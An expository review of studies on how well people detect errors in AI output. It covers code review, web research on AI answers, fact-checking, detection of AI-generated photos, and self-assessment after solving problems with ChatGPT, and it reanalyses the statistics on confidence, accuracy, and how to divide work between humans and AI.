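AI can also help with the checking. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, to review small programs containing planted problems, some of which were bugs and some of which made the code harder to maintain. The developers reviewed some programs alone, some starting from a GPT-4 review they could edit, and some starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this last kind of review themselves but presented it as an AI's work.

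| Starting point | Planted problems found (median) | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 3.7 |
| A complete review | 100% | 3.8 |

The differences in developers' confidence were not statistically significant. GPT-4's review didn't help them find more of the planted problems. The complete review doubled the share they found, but their confidence hardly changed, which is understandable because nobody had told them the review was complete. Their confidence therefore indicated almost nothing about how much they had missed.

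GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had found half of the rest, as they did when working alone, they would have reached about 71%. They reached 50%, which suggests they found only about one in seven of the problems GPT-4 had missed. Some of the missed problems were probably harder than average. But developers who started from GPT-4's reviews also commented on fewer different lines of code (371, against 484 without a review), so they seem to have concentrated on the places the reviews pointed out.

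With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment can't rule out a sizeable effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly halving the odds of finding a problem to doubling them.

More experienced developers were more confident but did not find significantly more problems. In the statistical model, an extra 20 years of experience was associated with half a point more confidence on the five-point scale. As with the maths examination markers, experience seems to have affected their confidence more than their performance.

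AI reviewers have improved a lot since then. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 changes to open-source software in which people had later confirmed a bug. The best reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, named the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. Even developers who simply accepted such a review would catch many bugs. However, the reviewers did much worse on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often requires knowledge of the wider project.

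In Yang and colleagues' study, the AI also found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before a change went into the software, and 64.2% of the bugs that people discovered only afterwards. It therefore found most of the bugs that human review had missed, without anyone having to ask the reviewers where they felt unsure. To keep the human and AI reviews separate, Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers finish their own before they look at the AI's.

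## Evaluators who research an AI's answer before judging it

The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study had only the code and their own reasoning to go on, but people who judge an AI's answer about law or medicine can usually look things up. Research could expose errors they would miss on their own, but it could also just make them more confident in whatever the AI told them.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

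Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias*, a study of scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In their main experiment, 106 UK freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 had already answered all 48 and explained its reasoning. It got 12 wrong, but participants knew only that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

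For each question, participants first used a slider to state how likely each answer was. They read the AI's answer and moved the slider again, then searched the web for about 20 minutes (without using other AI systems) and moved it one last time. About half also got a list of points to research, written by the same AI to help people check its answer. Ten other people, recruited separately, did their research without any help from the AI.

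| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 75% | |
| People who saw the AI's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| People who saw the AI's answer and its research list | 73% | 6 points |
| People without AI | 73% | 12 points |

Accepting every AI answer without checking would have given a score of 75% and saved about 16 hours. But web research could clearly answer many of these questions, since two of the ten people without AI got 90% and 88% right, more than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers. Two others without AI got only 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers may have raised the scores of poor researchers and lowered those of good ones, though ten people are too few to be sure.

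### Better informed and also surer

After researching the AI's answer, participants were more confident in it than before, even when it was wrong. But their confidence rose less over the whole process when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so they had learned something about its accuracy.

The published averages give a rough idea of the sizes. They use log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are 0 for a probability of 50% and 1.1 for 75%. Let *R* be the average rise in the log-odds that people gave the AI's answer, from the first slider setting to the last, when the AI was right. Let *W* be the rise when it was wrong. More confidence in a wrong answer means less in the correct one, so the average gain for the correct answer is

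0.75*R* − 0.25*W*

For people without the research list, this gain was 1.17, and the researchers' statistical model estimates *R* − *W* at about 0.72. Solving the two equations gives *R* ≈ 2.0 and *W* ≈ 1.3. Someone who started at 50% would end up 88% sure of the AI's answer when it was right and 78% sure when it was wrong. A person who knew only the AI's track record would have been 75% sure of every answer. By this estimate, the evaluators finished their research slightly surer of the wrong answers than that person.

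The formula also shows why a gain in the log-odds of the correct answer is weak evidence of learning. If people raised the log-odds of every answer the AI gave by the same amount *x*, the average log-odds of the correct answer would still rise by 0.5*x*, because the AI was usually right.

The last 39 participants could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, but they too became more confident in the AI's wrong answers. Participants who received the research list were just as persuaded by wrong answers as those who didn't, and less persuaded by right ones. Subject experts judged only about 40% of the points on the lists likely to lead a non-expert to useful information, so a better list might have helped.

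### Bias or misleading evidence

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias is a related tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. The two can combine when an evaluator first believes an answer because it came from an AI and then reads the search results as support for it.

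A wrong answer can also contain many true statements. An AI may describe a legal rule correctly and then apply it wrongly. An evaluator who looks up the rule finds that the AI got it right and becomes surer of the conclusion without having checked the step that failed. The first 67 participants had instructions that encouraged this: if they finished early, they were to use the remaining time to verify claims in the AI's answer. Later participants didn't have that instruction, but the pattern was similar.

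However, misleading evidence could also make unbiased evaluators surer of a wrong answer. The AI may have failed on exactly those questions where an ordinary web search leads to the wrong answer. Researchers could test this by comparing people who had seen the AI's answers to the 12 questions it got wrong with people who hadn't. If both groups chose the same wrong answers equally often, the AI's influence couldn't be the main cause.

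Research on false news shows that misleading search results can affect people's judgments. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people who searched online to check a false article became more likely to believe it. In one, about 1,000 people judged a false article before and after searching, and the share who thought it was true rose by 7 percentage points. Of those who had correctly called the article false, 17.6% switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had believed it switched to "false". Confirmation bias can't easily explain why so many people abandoned a correct belief.

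In the last experiment, the researchers recorded what Google showed people. Searching raised belief in false articles among those whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but had no detectable effect among those who saw only very reliable ones. People weren't randomly assigned good or bad results, so other differences between them, such as their search terms, may have contributed. When people pasted in the article's headline or link, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Someone who searches for an AI's exact wording might find pages with the same mistake, although Aslett and colleagues didn't study AI answers.

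In most of the experiments, searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. As in Recchia's experiment, some of the effect looks like people becoming more likely to believe any claim, true or false.

### When deferring is reasonable

Deferring to an AI isn't necessarily a bias. Let *b* again be the share of answers that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *w* the share of right answers rejected. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other, so the evaluator's accuracy is

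(1 − *b*)(1 − *w*) + *bd*

The AI's accuracy is 1 − *b*, so the evaluator does better than the AI only if

*d*/*w* > (1 − *b*)/*b*

If 25% of the AI's answers are wrong, an evaluator must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to judge more answers correctly than they would by accepting everything. If 5% are wrong, the evaluator must be more than 19 times as likely. However, an evaluator who accepted everything would catch no errors.

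People fell short in Recchia and colleagues' other experiment, in which 192 participants recruited online each answered four questions with the help of GPT-3.5. Participants could question the AI as much as they liked but couldn't use the web. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the AI, when asked directly beforehand, got exactly one of each person's four wrong.

Participants gave the right answer in 72 (38%) of the 192 cases where the AI had been wrong. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers. They were only about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and did slightly worse than the AI alone. In 20 of the 72 successes, the AI supported the correct answer during the conversation, so people could succeed by agreeing with it. In 40, they caught the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several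 of its replies.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who consulted an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right after longer conversations. They suggest that participants often relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and deferred to the AI when they didn't. This strategy is sensible, but it works only while people know things the AI doesn't. The evidence that participants used it is indirect, since people may also have had longer conversations about harder questions.

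Few participants in Recchia's web-research experiment had relevant expertise. Of the 116 people, including the ten without AI, 16 had professional experience or advanced training in medicine, 10 had it in law, and 3 had learned an invented language. This background made no significant difference to the results, but with so few people, the experiment could only have detected a large effect. A surgeon might still immediately recognise an error that a layperson couldn't find in 20 minutes.

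### Arguments for both answers

Making people consider the opposite view is one way to counter confirmation bias. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, half the participants first read the AI's arguments for each of the two answers and then questioned it like everyone else.

| | No arguments | Arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Average rise in log-odds of the AI's original answer | 1.60 | 1.07 |
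| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

People who had read both arguments moved less towards the AI's original answer. They were also more accurate when that answer was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance. The arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy.

The Brier score was significantly worse for the group that read both arguments. Both groups' reported scores are worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%. People who were right about 70% of the time would be unlikely to do that badly, so the scores probably add the squared errors for both possible answers, which doubles them. On the usual scale, they would be about 0.165 without the arguments and 0.188 with them. Giving the AI's original answer a 75% chance every time would also have scored 0.188.

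Recchia and colleagues say that people who hadn't read the arguments had better Brier scores because they put more confidence in an AI that was usually right, but that can't be the whole explanation. On average, participants began by giving the AI's original answer about a 53% chance of being correct. The average shifts from there correspond to final figures of about 85% without the arguments and 77% with them. If people had given those figures on every question, the 77% group would have had the slightly better Brier score, because 77% is closer to the AI's true accuracy of 75%. The two groups must therefore also have differed in how their confidence varied from question to question.

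Reading both sides may still be worthwhile for someone trying to catch an AI's errors. Better detection matters more when a missed error would be harmful, and a Brier score gives missed errors no extra weight.

### Sources, passages and explanations

Most people checking an AI's answer won't spend 20 minutes on it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three quicker ways to check details that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. Each of 162 members of the public judged 15 of these details, about 30% of which were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the AI's answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

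Irons and colleagues report how often people were right and how often they accepted an answer. If exactly 30% of answers were wrong, these figures also imply the share of wrong answers that people caught:

*d* = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance rate)/0.6

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
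| Wrong answers caught (estimated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (estimated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong (estimated) | 11% | 9% | 21% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Average time for a right judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

People who read an AI's explanation missed more than twice as many errors as people with the full article, but were about equally confident. Their average confidence doesn't look unreasonable, because they were right almost as often overall. They rarely rejected a correct answer, which made up for many of the errors they missed. At these rates, they would be more accurate overall than people with the full article if fewer than about 18% of the AI's answers were wrong. But about a fifth of the answers they accepted were wrong, and the averages don't show whether they felt less sure of those.

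This was a harsh test of AI explanations. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes produced objections anyway, which the researchers kept. An AI instructed to look for mistakes would probably have been more useful.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations together with links to sources. Each of the 308 participants saw eight difficult factual questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. They then answered each question themselves and rated their confidence in their own answer from 1 to 7.

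| What came with the AI's answer | Wrong answers rejected | Confidence when the AI was wrong | Confidence when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 4.92 | 4.55 |
| Explanation | 17% | 5.47 | 5.26 |
| Links to sources | 32% | 5.43 | 5.50 |
| Both | 23% | 5.61 | 5.83 |

When the AI was wrong, an explanation and a set of links each raised people's confidence by about half a point. But people caught more errors with links alone and fewer with an explanation alone. A rise in confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether an aid is helping people find mistakes. People opened a link only about a quarter of the time, so some of the added confidence came from the links simply being present.

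When the AI gave no links, people were more confident in their answers if the AI was wrong than if it was right. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the AI's wrong answers probably often matched what people already thought. On such questions, feeling certain is a particularly poor reason to skip a check.

Explanations did help when they contradicted themselves, because people were then more likely to reject the wrong answers. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half.

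### Photographs, where confidence did track accuracy

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) found a much closer link between confidence and accuracy. They showed 20 photographs to each of 136 people without forensic training. The photographs were of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts, and half were AI-generated. Participants called each one real or AI-generated, or said they were unsure, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

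When the evaluators gave a verdict, they were right 65% of the time. Their accuracy rose with their confidence, from about 30% at a rating of 2 to 82% at a rating of 7. The researchers treated a rating of 1 as a 50% chance of being right and 7 as certainty. On that scale, the evaluators' average rating of 5.2 corresponds to about 85%, so they were still overconfident by some 20 points.

The range from 30% to 82% probably overstates how informative the ratings were. Guessing would give 50%, so 30% is oddly low, and the high average rating suggests that few people chose a 2. Tan and colleagues also combined the verdicts and confidence ratings to rank the photographs by how synthetic they looked to people. A synthetic photograph ranked above a real one 69% of the time. The verdicts alone would have achieved about 65%, so the confidence ratings added only a little.

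Several differences between the tasks could explain why confidence was more useful here than in Recchia's web-research experiment:

- **Nobody had given the participants an answer.** Their confidence came from the photograph itself, whereas Recchia's participants had already read a plausible argument, whether the answer was right or wrong.
- **Some fakes were much easier to spot than others.** People caught 93% of the images from the weakest generator but only 49% from the strongest. Obvious flaws make people both confident and correct.
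- **Accepting everything was a bad strategy.** Half the photographs were fake, while three-quarters of GPT-4's answers were right, so participants judging photographs had less reason to assume that an item was fine.

The two studies also measured different things. Tan and colleagues report how often people were right at each level of confidence, while Recchia and colleagues report how confidence in the AI's answer changed. Recchia's participants became less sure of wrong answers than of right ones, so their final confidence may also have partly separated their correct judgements from their mistakes.

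Tan and colleagues' figures also combine "real" verdicts with "synthetic" ones, so they don't show how well confidence separated real photographs from the fakes people missed. People missed 35% of the fakes, so with equal numbers of real and fake photographs, about 35% of those they called real were fake.

The fastest fifth of verdicts, which took about 12 seconds, were 72% accurate, while the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes, were 61% accurate. People probably spent longer on the harder photographs, so this doesn't show that looking longer made their judgement worse. But it suggests that a long, inconclusive check should make a person less confident in the verdict, even though the effort may make it feel more reliable.

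## Self-assessment after solving problems with AI

People who solve a problem with an AI's help and then say how well they did are judging their own work and, if the AI did most of the reasoning, partly judging the AI too. The studies below often don't separate these two judgments.

### Law-school reasoning problems with ChatGPT

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had people in the United States solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. *Computers in Human Behavior* published the study in October 2025, but the figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

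In the first experiment, 246 people solved problems with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open beside them and had to send it at least one prompt per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right. On average they got 13.0 right and thought they had got 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who solved the same problems without AI averaged 9.5, and ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7.

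The participants believed they would have got 11.6 questions right without ChatGPT, so they thought it had raised their score by 4.9. The actual gain over the earlier sample was 3.5. On these figures, overrating ChatGPT's help accounts for about two-fifths of their overestimate. The rest comes from overrating what they could have done alone, which people also do when no AI is involved.

They also overrated ChatGPT, guessing that it would get about 17 or 18 right on its own. 59% described relying on it heavily, for instance by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. These heavy users could have overestimated their own scores simply because they overestimated ChatGPT. Someone who relies on a chatbot this way and expects 17 right answers from any leading model will be overconfident with one that gets 14 and underconfident with one that gets 19.

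The second experiment had its own group working without AI. The researchers also promised both groups a small bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 245 | 207 |
| Correct answers, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated correct answers | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers (0 to 100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0 to 100) | 83 | 73 |
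| Area under the curve | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Both groups overestimated their scores by the same amount, but the ChatGPT users expected a smaller share of their mistakes. They expected to get 2.9 problems wrong and got 6.7 wrong, so they predicted 43% as many errors as they made. The people without AI predicted 62% as many as they made.

Confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both groups, and about as well as it did for the physicians and pathologists. Under the bell-curve model, rechecking the 20% of answers that a typical ChatGPT user felt least sure about would cover only about 28% of the wrong ones.

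### Knowing about AI

The ChatGPT users also filled in a questionnaire on their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical skill with it. People who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores by more (the correlation was 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second), but they did not score any better. The other two parts correlated more weakly with overestimation, and only one of their four correlations across the two experiments was statistically significant.

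In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Aalto University's announcement of the journal version, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". That is too strong, because a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimates. In the first experiment, someone whose technical understanding was one standard deviation above average overestimated their score by about 0.8 of a question more than the average person.

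The questionnaire also measured what people said they knew about AI. People who tend to rate themselves highly will claim both more knowledge of AI and a higher score, so the correlation could arise even if that knowledge had no effect. The researchers could have tested this by giving the questionnaire to the people who worked without AI, but they didn't. If those people had shown the same correlation, it would have had little to do with using AI.

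### What happened to the Dunning–Kruger pattern

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on a test overestimated themselves the most, while the best performers tended to underestimate themselves. Their explanation was that people who lack the skill to solve a problem also lack the skill to recognise a wrong solution.

Researchers usually show this "Dunning–Kruger effect" by sorting people into quarters by score and comparing each quarter's average score with its average estimate. Fernandes and colleagues cite critics, including Gignac and Zajenkowski, who argue that the pattern may be a statistical artefact.

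This pattern can appear even when people don't differ in self-knowledge. Suppose everyone has the same ability and would get 10 questions out of 20 right on average, and everyone estimates 12. By luck, the bottom quarter will average about 7 and the top quarter about 13, so the bottom quarter appears to overestimate by 5 and the top quarter to underestimate by 1. This is regression to the mean, which also makes doctors look overconfident on hard cases.

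To get around this, Fernandes and colleagues fitted a model that treats a person's score as partly luck. Write θ for a person's ability and Φ for the function that turns a position on the bell curve into a probability. Then

expected share right = Φ(θ)

expected self-estimate = Φ((θ + *b*)/σ)

The bias *b* raises everyone's estimate, and the noise term σ controls how closely estimates follow ability. Estimates rise fully with ability when σ is 1, but bunch towards the middle when it is above 1, so weak performers overestimate by more than strong ones do. The researchers count this as a Dunning–Kruger effect only if *b* is above 0 and σ is above 1.

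In the first experiment, σ was 1.78 for the earlier sample without AI and 1.01 for the ChatGPT users. The fitted values imply these self-estimates:

| Share a person would really get right | Estimate without AI | Estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 41% |
| 75% | 69% | 87% |

So the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared because strong performers now overestimated themselves too. Weak performers judged themselves no more accurately than before. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how AI affects self-assessment, likewise argues that this result isn't just a stronger Dunning–Kruger effect.

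The effect may not have vanished. Scores varied less with ChatGPT, and nobody in the first experiment got more than 16 questions right, so the sample had hardly any of the top performers who normally underestimate themselves. The usual comparison still showed part of the pattern, with the lowest-scoring group overestimating by 4.5 questions and the highest-scoring by 1.7. In the second experiment, σ was 1.13 with ChatGPT, and the 95% interval ran from 0.93 to 1.36, so a weak effect may remain.

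Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled while leaving them unaware of how well they were doing. When ChatGPT supplies most of the answers, a person's score is also a poor measure of their own reasoning, the subject of the original theory.

### A claimed gap between confidence and verification

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. There were 21 participants in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third, with some people leaving and others joining in between. In each wave they tried the same four maths problems, and could use ChatGPT if they wanted. The survey asked whether they thought the solution was right and whether they could prove it. These are the results from the last wave:

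| Problem | Thought it was right | Said they could prove it | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 20% of 150 | 100% | 91% | 95% |
| Identify a right-angled triangle | 94% | 81% | 81% |
| Find the probability of two linked draws | 88% | 71% | 67% |
| Maximise profit within constraints | 94% | 80% | 48% |

Hümmer and colleagues' data can't support their claim of "definitive evidence" that the main difficulty in working with AI has moved from producing solutions to checking them.

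The study compared what people said about their ability to prove a solution with whether the submitted answers were right. For the first three problems, the share who said they could prove the solution was close to the share of right answers. The study did not measure how good people were at checking, however. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that future researchers give people AI solutions containing deliberate mistakes and see whether they find them.

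Only the hardest problem shows a large gap between belief and accuracy, and the size of that gap is uncertain. The paper's table of correct answers puts accuracy in the last wave at 47.8%, but its summary table puts it at 13.0%, so the gap is either 46 or 81 percentage points. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on that wave, gives the larger gap in its abstract.

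Even the smaller figure comes from comparing different groups of people. The questions about belief and proof were meant for those who had used ChatGPT, but the accuracy figure covers all 23 answers. In a sample this small, 93.8% must be 15 out of 16 people. If 11 of the 23 answers were right, those 16 people could have given between 4 and 11 of the right ones, which would put the gap between 25 and 69 percentage points.

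A gap of 25 points still wouldn't necessarily mean overconfidence, because the survey asked for a yes or no, and someone who is only 65% sure of an answer will say yes.

The evidence for a trend over time is no stronger. The share of people who felt able to check solutions to "difficult" problems fell from 86% (about 18 of 21) in the first wave to 68% (about 15 of 22) in the last. Chance could easily produce that difference, and the participants had also changed. On the hardest of the four problems, the share who said they could prove their solution rose from 67% to 80%.

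The study also had no group working without AI, and its results don't show accuracy separately for people who used ChatGPT and people who didn't. People may be just as wrong about hard maths problems they solve on paper. If half the answers to a problem are wrong, people are still having trouble producing solutions as well as checking them.

### Students who rated most AI outputs perfect

In Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), *Beyond Correctness*, 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney kept journals of their use of AI in coursework. They rated 790 of 962 AI outputs (about 82%) as "perfect", 167 as having minor flaws, and only five as having major errors.

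Nobody checked whether the outputs were correct, so it is unclear whether the students were too trusting. According to the coding of their journals, the students reported a factual, logical, technical or formatting error in 29 outputs, about 3% of the total. If 10% of the outputs contained such an error, the students reported at most 30% of those outputs. If only 4% did, they may have reported three-quarters. Both rates are possible because much of the coursework was work such as describing users' needs and designing screens, where an AI's suggestion can be unsuitable without being wrong. About three-quarters of the students' interventions dealt with unsuitable suggestions of this kind.

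The journal also gave students a reason to choose "perfect", because they had to describe what they had done about any output they rated as flawed. Shakiba and Chaffey acknowledge that this may have affected the ratings, and that students may have adapted, without reporting it, outputs they had called perfect.

The students also rated their confidence in evaluating each output, from 1 to 5. On average, the same student was 0.43 points less confident after reporting minor flaws than after calling an output perfect. The laboratory experiments on detection found the opposite pattern, with people less sure when they reported that something was absent. Finding one flaw may have made the students wonder what else was wrong. Only 25 students gave both ratings, and the outputs were not independently checked, so it is unclear which ratings deserved more confidence.

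Researchers would need expert marks for the same outputs to tell whether the students were overconfident. To find out whether AI caused any overconfidence, they would also need students to judge similar work by people, preferably without knowing who or what had produced it.

### Whether AI causes the overconfidence

The strongest evidence here, from Fernandes and colleagues' second experiment, suggests that ChatGPT made little difference to how much people overestimated their scores. Based on the published statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.9 of a question less overestimation with ChatGPT to 0.7 more. The first experiment had suggested that AI roughly doubled overestimation, but it used the earlier sample for comparison, and that sample had answered under different conditions. The doubling did not reappear when the researchers recruited their own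 comparison group.

ChatGPT users were less overconfident than people working without AI, if the confidence ratings for single answers are read as percentages, which is only a rough guide. ChatGPT users' confidence averaged about 85% and they were right 67% of the time, a difference of 18 points. People without AI averaged 75% confidence and were right 49% of the time, a difference of 27 points.

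The two groups may differ in more than their use of AI. The preprint doesn't report whether the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. They also excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. If the excluded people had guessed the answers and still claimed an average score, keeping them would have made the group without AI look more overconfident.

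ChatGPT may still have harmed people's self-assessment. It raised their scores by 3.6 questions, and people usually overestimate themselves less when they do better. In the group without AI, those who got about 13 right overestimated by only one or two questions, compared with 3.8 for the average ChatGPT user. But some of those high scorers were lucky, so they aren't a fair comparison. A fairer comparison would be a group working without AI on problems easy enough that they also averaged 13 right. If that group overestimated by much less than 3.8, something about using ChatGPT would be keeping people's estimates too high.

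*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of 704 people, compared four groups that had an AI assistant with one that didn't. Participants predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and all five groups underestimated themselves on average. The group without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 questions, and the group with only the AI assistant by 0.53. The five groups did not differ statistically significantly in how much they underestimated their scores or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

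When combined, however, the four AI groups underestimated their scores by about a third of a question less than the people without AI did (95% confidence interval roughly 0.04 to 0.64). AI may therefore have slightly raised people's expectations relative to their scores, though the people with AI were still underconfident. This evidence is weak because the groups were combined after the results were known.

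## Fact-checking at Google DeepMind: dividing work by AI confidence

In most of the cases so far, people's own confidence was a weak guide to their mistakes. Another option is to have an AI grade everything first and send people only the items on which it has low confidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using the task of checking facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot. The AI fact-checker was also built from a Gemini model.

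### Selective prediction and learning to defer

In selective prediction, a system answers only the items where its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to someone else. The basic version doesn't account for how well that person will do.

*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of research on people working with AI, credits Madras and colleagues with proposing learning to defer as a way to consider the person's expertise and weaknesses. In its simplest form, the system estimates the chance *a* that the AI is right about an item and the chance *h* that the person is, and hands the item to the person if *h* is larger than *a*.

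The two approaches can disagree. Suppose the threshold is 70%. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right and the person has a 40% chance, selective prediction gives the item to the person, which makes a mistake more likely. If the AI has an 80% chance and the person has a 95% chance, selective prediction leaves the item with the AI, even though the person is more likely to be right.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) works out the best way to divide items when the person is equally sure of every one. The AI should handle items where its confidence is above the point at which it becomes more likely to be right than the person, and the person should handle the rest. How much this helps depends on the AI's resolution as well as its accuracy. Suppose people are right 75% of the time, and one AI is right 85% of the time but always equally confident. That AI should do everything, and the result is 85%.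 A second AI is right only 80% of the time, but it is right on 90% of the three-quarters of items where its confidence is high and on 50% of the rest. If people take the rest and still get 75% right, the total is about 86%, slightly better than the result with the more accurate AI.

Jain and colleagues used a single threshold on the AI's confidence, as in selective prediction, but chose it based on how accurate the AI and people would be together.

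### How the AI rated a sentence

The 1,918 test sentences came from replies that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Jain and colleagues had trained on examples written by people. For each sentence, it worked through five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
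3. Select the most relevant quotations, word for word.
4. Explain whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. Rate the whole sentence as accurate or inaccurate. One false claim is enough to make it inaccurate.

The researchers ran the AI 50 times on every sentence. A program threw out the runs that broke the required format, leaving an average of about 33 per sentence. The more common rating became the AI's verdict, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 runs rated a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

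This measure, called self-consistency, assumes that an AI is more likely to be right when it keeps reaching the same answer. The AI never has to report how sure it is.

For comparison, 475 people recruited online checked the same sentences without help from the AI fact-checker. Jain and colleagues had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, but either figure is below the AI's 87.7%.)

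### How 280 sentences raised the total

Jain and colleagues set the threshold at 0.62. When the AI's confidence was higher than that, its verdict stood. Otherwise, the human majority decided. This sent 280 sentences to people. The figures for the other 1,638 follow from the published totals:

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
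| 62% or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People found the low-confidence sentences harder too, but their accuracy fell by much less than the AI's. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right about 169 times and people about 200 times. The gain in overall accuracy is the share of sentences handed over, multiplied by the difference in accuracy on them:

280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 10.8 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

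This raised the total from 87.7% to 89.3%. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, it took about 51 human ratings to get one more sentence right.

The AI's confidence predicted its mistakes well. The 280 sentences were 15% of the set but contained 47% of the AI's errors. Under the bell-curve model, that corresponds to an area under the curve of about 0.80, compared with 0.62 to 0.66 for the physicians, pathologists and ChatGPT users in earlier sections.

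The AI made the other 53% of its errors, about 125, on sentences where it had high confidence, so even perfect fact-checkers working on the remaining sentences could have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues report accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake together, rather than detection rates. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from catching false sentences that the AI had passed and how much from accepting true sentences that it had rejected.

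### How certain the gain is

The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which tends to overstate it. But the exact choice mattered little, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone. The same threshold also beat the AI when they later collected new human ratings. However, this second test used the same sentences and AI ratings, so it doesn't show that the threshold would work on new material.

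The verdicts used as the standard of truth are a bigger worry. Three people with special training in fact-checking rated each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as correct. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of these verdicts and found them very accurate. However, mistakes are probably most common on sentences where the evidence is unclear, and the AI is also likely to disagree with itself on those sentences. If trained and untrained people tend to make the same mistakes, an AI that avoids them will be marked wrong.

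Each time the trained checkers and the human majority were both wrong and the AI was right, correcting the standard would take a point from the people and give one to the AI. About 15 such cases, or 5% of the 280 sentences, would erase the people's 30-point lead.

### What to show people about the AI's work

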